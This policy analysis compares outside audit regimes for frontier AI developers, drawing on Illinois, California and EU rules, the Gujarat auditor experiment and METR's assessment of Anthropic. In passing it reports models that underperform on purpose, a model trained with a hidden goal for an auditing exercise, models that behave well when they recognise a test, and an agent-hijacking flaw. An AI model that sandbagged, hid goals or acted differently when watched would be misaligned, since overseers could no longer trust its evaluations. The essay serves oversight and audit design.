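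| Assessment | Main question | How often | Can officials see the unredacted report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit (enacted) | Compliance | Yearly | Not routinely |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Compliance | Yearly | Probably, but the clauses conflict |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Adequacy | At least every six months | Yes |
| New York S10373 (bill) | Compliance, and whether the framework is clear enough to assess | Yearly | Yes, on request |

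### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's main outside assessment for high-risk AI happens before a product goes on sale, and the assessor, called a notified body, can refuse to approve the product. For example, a company that makes software to identify people from camera footage would apply to a notified body under Annex VII of the AI Act. The notified body first examines the company's quality management system and then the product's technical documentation.

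The notified body can access the data the company used to train and test the system. It can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after other ways of checking have failed. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for systems on the Annex III list. If the system fails because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again. The notified body also returns periodically to check that the company is following its procedures.

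This comes closer to assessing safety than the Illinois audit does, because the notified body compares the product with legal requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. But very few AI systems need it. Outside regulated products, only biometric systems can need a notified body, and normally only if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. If the biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

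General-purpose models do not go through this procedure. A face-recognition start-up might therefore need a certificate before its first sale, while the developer of a model that could help plan a cyberattack would not.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with yearly audits in a related field, online platform regulation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints, explaining how recommendation algorithms work, and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children.

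The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and then one overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and either adopt them or explain why not. The audit report and the platform's response go to the regulators and, with redactions, to the public.

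Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and many of the overall opinions were negative. This sounds alarming, but the arithmetic makes it likely. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all would be

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08,

so it would get a negative opinion about 92% of the time. The separate conclusions are more informative. A platform that answers a few complaints late is in a very different position from one that has ignored a risk to children, although both get the same overall result.

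The main criticism of these audits is that their criteria are unclear and partly set by the companies being audited. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but judging whether its measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the law requires, is much harder because there is no agreed way to assess any of the three. Under the EU's audit rules, platforms give auditors their own benchmarks for compliance, and auditors have relied on these and on the platforms' definitions of unclear terms. A platform can thus influence its result by setting a low standard for success. Frontier developers in Illinois will have even more influence, because they write most of the criteria themselves.

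### How much an audit could detect

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in more auditing, but the levels are useful even to someone who doubts that audits should be mandatory.

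| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that outside testers can bring out; some honest mistakes | Risks elsewhere in the company; most deliberate deception |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, computing records and interviews across the company | Company tests that did not happen as described; signs that a model underperformed on purpose; differences between the audited and released models | Subtle errors; carefully planned deception |
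| AAL-3: high | Several years; full access to the model's internals, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Deception elaborate enough to survive this scrutiny |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous verification of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion | Deception too minor to affect it |

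An honest mistake is much easier to find than a lie. If an engineer accidentally ran the weapons test on an old version of a model, an AAL-2 auditor would probably notice from the version number in the log. If managers had falsified the log, the auditor might have to compare it with records of what the company's computers were doing at the time, and those records could be false too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading developers soon move to AAL-2. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally possible. The audits available now are poor at catching a dishonest developer, which matters for any law that relies on them to do so.

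The Illinois act does not set a level, and its audit does not fit neatly into the scale. The auditor's right to internal documents could give it more access than an AAL-1 audit would. But the act does not require the auditor to run its own tests, which even an AAL-1 audit would include.

The paper also argues that auditors should assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer might have excellent safeguards on its public chatbot and much weaker ones on a version for a single customer. Or it might protect its public service well but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards. The Illinois audit is fairly good on this point because the framework has to cover all of the developer's frontier models, its security and its internal use.

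A finding can also go out of date within days. If the developer connects a model to a new tool or loosens a filter, earlier test results may no longer describe what customers are using. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule would do something similar, but an Illinois developer could leave an outdated report on its website until the next audit.

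### Auditing without accepted standards

A common objection to these audits is that they are premature because nobody agrees on what to audit against. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois act comes from accounting. Those standards cover how to plan an audit, collect evidence and stay independent, and much of this carries over to AI, but they do not specify how well a model must resist requests for help with a weapon.

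The objection is weakest for compliance audits, because an auditor does not need an international standard to check whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run. The objection is much stronger when auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate. Two IVOs could disagree about the same safeguards, with no accepted way to settle who was right, and a developer would prefer the more lenient one.

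Supporters of audits reply that audits shouldn't wait for standards, because they help to produce them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to create a way to update standards based on real outcomes. An auditor who had worked for three developers would know if one tested each model for two days and the others for two months, a detail that standards committees rarely see.

The history of accounting supports this reply, since audits did lead to standards, but only after one had failed badly. American securities laws led to compulsory audits of public companies in the 1930s, before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported about $19 million of assets that did not exist, including stock in warehouses that its auditors had never inspected. The next year the accountants' professional body told auditors to check stock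 physically and confirm debts with customers. A similar failure in an audit for catastrophic risks could lead to much worse harm than financial loss.

Audits are therefore more likely to produce good standards if someone has the job of learning from them before a disaster. California has made a start with new laws that set what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's S10373 would require the regulator to review its audit rules every year and update them where necessary to fix gaps that audits reveal. The Illinois agency can recommend changes to the act, but it will have to base them on redacted reports.

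## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditor

A developer in Illinois will choose its own auditor, pay the fee and decide each year whether to hire the same firm again. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers it a bribe. Suppose the contract brings an audit firm $1 million in profit a year and would normally last another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%, honesty costs the firm, on average,

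(0.4 − 0.1) × $5 million = $1.5 million.

Suppose also that the firm would lose $20 million of future business if someone exposed a false report. Leniency then stops paying only if the chance of exposure is above

1.5 / 20 = 7.5%.

A government can change the auditor's incentives in two ways. It can take the choice of auditor away from the developer, so that the auditor no longer loses its contract for writing a critical report. Or it can have someone re-check audits often enough that inaccurate ones are likely to be exposed. An experiment with polluting factories in India used both methods.

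### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules seemed strict: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

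*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

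The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. For these factories:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
- staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks;
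- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left the average unchanged.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

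Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. A law that relies mainly on auditors' qualifications may therefore not prevent false reports.

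The factories with honest audits also polluted less. Their average readings fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what a factory did only if it expected to be penalized for a bad result. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

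The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. The pollution readings auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. The fall in pollution depended partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

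### What would carry over to AI

The common pool would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose a state had ten large frontier developers and a proper audit cost $3 million. If the state also re-checked two audits a year at half that price, the total would be

10 × $3 million + 2 × $1.5 million = $33 million,

or $3.3 million per developer. That is less than 0.7% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, so cost is a poor reason to let developers pay their auditors directly.

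Random assignment would be harder with so few companies. An auditor might need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, and changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. A state could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, choose one of the rest at random and keep it in place for, say, three years.

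A small market also makes each client more valuable to an auditor. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 factories, so losing one would have had little effect on its income. An AI auditor with two frontier developers as clients would lose half its income if one left. Duflo and colleagues thought that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but added that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

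The re-checks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second person could measure the same pollutants at the same chimney a few days later, but no similar measurement can confirm an AI auditor's conclusion that safeguards are "adequate". Much of a compliance audit, however, covers facts that someone else can verify, such as whether a test took place before a release or how many changes to a model's safeguards had a manager's approval. A second auditor could repeat a random fifth of those checks. It could also rerun a test of the model if the developer had kept the exact version. A different result would not prove that the first auditor had lied, because testers who try harder often get more dangerous answers.

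Regulators could also plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed did not have the model's weights or training data. A similar exercise could show whether an auditor is skilled enough to approve. It would reveal little about the auditor's honesty, because an auditor who knows it is being tested has no client to please.

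Auditors can be paid a bonus for accuracy only if there is a trusted second measurement to check their findings against, so for now a bonus would suit only the factual checks. Paying auditors for each fault they find would be a mistake, since they could earn more by calling every late form a violation.

### The rules in Illinois

The Illinois bans on mutual financial interests and result-based fees stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report. They do not change the calculation at the start of this section, because the developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year.

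The Illinois act does not define "financial interest". A consulting contract worth more than the audit might count as one, but the act does not specifically prohibit an auditor from selling the developer other services. It also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. No state office approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to decide whether an auditor has the "demonstrated competence" the act requires.

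### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One creates a voluntary mark of quality for auditors, and the other creates a compulsory register.

The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations. An earlier version would have given this work to a new commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

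The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation. These must take account of false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Cybersecurity matters because a thief who could not get into a developer's systems might find the developer's secrets in the auditor's systems.

A designated organisation can accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The limit to market rates prevents a developer from disguising a bribe as a generous fee. But in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for real measurements. If most developers want a cheap, clean report, the market rate for AI audits could also fall below the cost of doing them properly. A minimum fee or minimum number of hours would deal with that better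 than a market-rate rule.

Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include its audit findings, so the state could have trouble noticing an organisation that passes everyone it audits.

Working groups will help write the criteria, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are feasible, but they share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

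SB 813 does not require any company to hire a designated organisation. A developer might hire one to reassure customers, or because a court can treat the audit as relevant evidence if someone sues.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit in the state without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects whistleblowers inside audit firms.

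The legislature weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. The 2025 draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or negotiating for such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. The law also forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This ban is broader than the Illinois one but more open to dispute.

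Accountants licensed in California are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids giving accounting firms two sets of ethics rules. A board with expertise in company accounts may also have to decide whether someone audited a language model competently.

The register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That would probably be too much for a five-person group of researchers, though a large accounting firm could afford it.

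### Virginia's licensing plan

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as introduced in January, would have created a stricter scheme in which a state agency licensed verification organisations. Each applicant would have named the risks it wanted to verify, proposed an acceptable level for each and explained how to measure it. The licence would have covered only the risks for which the agency found the plan adequate, so an organisation licensed only to assess cyberattack risks could not have used its licence to vouch for a model's knowledge of biology.

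Applicants would have had to show independence from the whole AI industry, not just from one client. Licence fees would have helped to pay for state audits of the organisations. The organisations would also have reported their combined results every year. However, the bill left detailed funding rules to the agency, and an organisation that earned all its income from AI companies would have found it hard to claim independence from them.

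The bill also told the agency to revoke a licence if a verified system caused material harm of the kind the organisation was supposed to prevent, although the agency could first allow time to fix the problem. This would have given verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it would have punished bad luck too. If an organisation verified 50 systems and each had a 1% chance of causing such harm, the chance of at least one case would be

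1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

A careful organisation might respond by refusing to assess anything dangerous, which would leave the riskiest systems to less careful ones.

None of this became law. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the version that passed only ordered a legislative commission to study whether such a framework was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026.

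### Company auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. At the time, large American accounting firms checked each other's work through peer review. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

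Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit corporation registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Fees from public companies and brokers fund it. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors. The lead partner on an audit has to change every five years, but the firm can stay. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The EU requires companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

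Requiring a company to change audit firms might help when an auditor has become too friendly with its client. Gujarat set a three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same factory, but false reporting was still widespread, presumably because each factory could choose another lenient auditor when the limit ran out. Few firms know how to audit a frontier AI developer, so forced changes would also lose expertise. Rotating the lead auditor and having someone other than the developer choose the firm would probably achieve more.

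Inspection is the part of the system most worth copying. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion. They found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported further improvement in 2025. These rates overstate how common bad audits are because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But the rates are still high for a profession with decades of detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections, and AI auditors, as a new profession, should not expect to do better at first.

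The inspectors depend on political support. House Republicans voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the securities regulator, but the Senate dropped the proposal. In June 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

### The PIP breast implants

The German firm TÜV Rheinland, one of Europe's notified bodies, certified the quality system and design documents of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Those documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, several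 hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that testing the implants had not been its job. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. A French appeal court later still found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud.

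The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests during them, but sets no similar minimum for unannounced visits. An AI company could deceive an auditor much as PIP did, by showing the auditor a carefully filtered dataset and training the commercial product on another. Computing records could serve the same purpose as the gel invoices, because a training run or a large set of tests uses processors for a measurable time.

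| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who approves assessors? | Who checks their work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | State regulator | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Common pool | State regulator | Engineering colleges |
| US company audits | Independent directors | Company | PCAOB | PCAOB inspectors |
| EU notified bodies | Provider | Provider | National authority | National authority |
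| Illinois AI audits | Developer | Developer | Nobody | No routine check |
| California SB 813 | Company that wants an assessment | Usually that company | State agency | State agency can suspend |
| Virginia bill (not enacted) | Not specified | Left mostly to regulations | State agency | State audits |

### Government testers

A government could do the assessments itself, so that auditors aren't paid by the companies they assess. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, usually under voluntary agreements with developers.

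Government testers can also use classified information. A private auditor may not know which details about nuclear weapons are secret, so it cannot easily tell whether a model has revealed one. Government testers also see models from several competing companies and can notice if one has much weaker safeguards than the rest.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But a finding like this does not amount to an audit. The UK institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, and a developer that dislikes a voluntary arrangement can give the testers less time or stop taking part.

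The United States moved closer to compulsory testing in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), from The Information, reports that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

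Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a test for weapons knowledge would help developers train their models to pass it and might help someone build a weapon. But officials could keep dangerous questions secret and still publish who does the testing, what kinds of result lead to a delay and how a developer can appeal. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats developers with similar results alike.

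Public assessors can also have conflicts of interest. They may fear displeasing a minister who wants the country's AI companies to succeed or wants to punish a particular company. Staff who hope to work for a developer later have much the same incentive to please it as a private auditor who fears losing a client. Governments also struggle to keep experts because they pay far less than frontier developers, and taxpayers fund the assessments unless the law charges developers for them.

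These objections are good reasons not to give one government office the whole job. The Gujarat results suggest a mixed arrangement in which private firms do most of the audits, a public body chooses the firms and pays them with developers' money, and government testers re-check a sample. Governments would then need far fewer experts than if they did every audit themselves, and a lenient private firm would run a real risk of being caught.

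### The supply of auditors

All these schemes need people who can do the work. A UK government report in November 2024 estimated that 524 firms in the country, employing about 12,600 people, sold AI assurance, which includes audits, tests and advice. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Many firms can check a company's procedures or look for bias in a hiring tool, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus.

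The groups that can do that are much smaller. One of the best known, METR, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Donations remove the pressure to please a paying client, but METR still depends on developers for access, and donors might not want to fund a compulsory yearly audit of every large developer.

Accounting firms know how to sample records, document evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but have less experience with frontier models. Illinois lets an auditor contract with technical experts instead of employing them, so a large accounting firm could hire a small group of model testers for each audit. This would quickly increase the supply of auditors, but it could leave the lead auditor signing conclusions that only the subcontractor understands.

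A strict rule against auditors with ties to the industry would shrink the supply further, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. Banning all of them would exclude too many. Barring auditors from assessing a former employer or joining a recent client for a year or two would exclude much less expertise, and California's legislature should not have dropped its version of this rule.

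Professional standards for AI auditing are at an early stage. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, began offering a qualification in AI auditing the same year. Both could help an auditor examine a developer's procedures, but neither shows that an auditor can find a dangerous capability the developer missed.

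Demand for audits will probably grow faster than these qualifications. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. California's designation criteria are due the same day, and its register does not have to open until a year later. The first auditors of frontier developers will therefore probably start work before any American state has approved them.

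## What outside assessors are allowed to see

An honest, well-paid auditor can still miss a serious problem if the developer controls what it sees. Take the developer that promised extra safeguards for any model that answers 60% of a set of biological-weapons questions. Each kind of access would let an outsider check only some of the claims about that promise.

| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
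|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses 100 particular weapons questions | The model could not answer them without the product's filters |
| Test interface with fewer restrictions | The model scores at least 60% with the filters off | The model has no dangerous ability that the testers failed to bring out |
| Model internals, including the weights | A little extra training restores answers the model had learned to refuse | The developer ran its weapons test before release |
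| Training records | The training data, as recorded, did not include the test questions | Managers acted on the test result |
| Staff interviews | The manager in charge knows what to do if a model reaches 60% | The test log is genuine |
| Internal documents | A manager signed off the safeguards before the release date | The safeguards would stop a determined user |

Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. A laboratory with the model's weights might never see a manager's memo overruling its findings, and an Illinois auditor could read that memo without ever querying the model.

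### Why questioning a model is not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the original argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. The paper also described "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and tested the model.

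Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts will miss the problem with probability

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt make a dangerous answer more likely, keep those changes and repeat. This usually finds failures much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

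Developers object that sharing weights makes theft more likely. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or run their analyses remotely on the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the model.

Later evidence has strengthened the argument for deeper access. In the exercise with a hidden goal, only the team without the weights or training data failed, although four teams are too few to be conclusive. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so they may behave well under questioning but not in ordinary use. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Assessors would need access to the model's internals to run that experiment.

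Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies, and point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether someone softened a bad result. To audit a whole company, auditors would need access to its models, its governance records and information about how it divides its computing power.

### The Illinois access clause

Assessors can themselves be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information either time.

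The Illinois act lets a developer impose security rules on its auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Under the act, for example, the developer can restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials, require review at the developer's own premises, and require confidentiality. Each of these rules is reasonable in some circumstances but can also limit what an auditor finds or reports.

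On-site review, perhaps in a locked room without phones or outside computers, makes records hard to copy. It also separates the auditor from its own software and from colleagues who could help interpret a file. The developer's staff can see which records the auditor requests and prepare their explanations.

Limits on notes can do more damage. Suppose an auditor reads in March that engineers ran the weapons test on the 3rd, and in June sees a log that dates it to the 12th. Without notes, the auditor may not be able to show that the dates conflict, and nobody can re-check its work later. The act exempts auditors' notes and working papers from freedom-of-information requests if officials obtain them, but if a developer bans notes, officials will have none to obtain. A total ban would probably conflict with the auditing standards that the act requires, since auditors normally have to document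 their evidence. Auditors of American public companies, for example, must keep their papers for seven years. Storing the notes in a safe at the developer's office would protect secrets with much less harm to the audit.

Confidentiality terms could stop an auditor from telling officials about a danger that falls outside the audit. The act's whistleblower section protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents but does not mention outside auditors.

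Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having AI software summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. If only some of the team see the material, the lead auditor may have to sign a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. A summary could leave out a crucial detail, and if the developer's own model wrote it, the auditor would be relying on the product under review.

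The right of access also has gaps. It covers "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but the act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview anyone or test a model. The act also does not specify who settles disputes over what is necessary. Its penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have the required audit done, but does not specifically mention one that withholds documents. To penalize a developer for withholding them, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without those documents was not the audit the act requires.

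The duty to justify redactions in the auditor's report helps readers only a little. A label such as "trade secret: training method" explains why a paragraph is missing, but readers also need to know whether the auditor's conclusion depended on that paragraph.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it negotiated a right to tell readers this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of voluntary access because Anthropic shared a great deal and then redacted much of it.

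METR's work on Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, training compute figures, test scores for unreleased models, studies of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model.

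METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

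The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the public figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the rate of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR also based its judgement on evidence that the reader cannot see.

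Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, because a rival could use the information to build dangerous models sooner. But the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or for commercial advantage.

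A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, though White (2026), writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a case for keeping material from the public was not a case for keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His distinction is right because the risk of helping rivals comes mainly from publication, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

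Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may be more willing to reveal how they control their agents than how they train their models.

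### The public and private risk reports

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR saw a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

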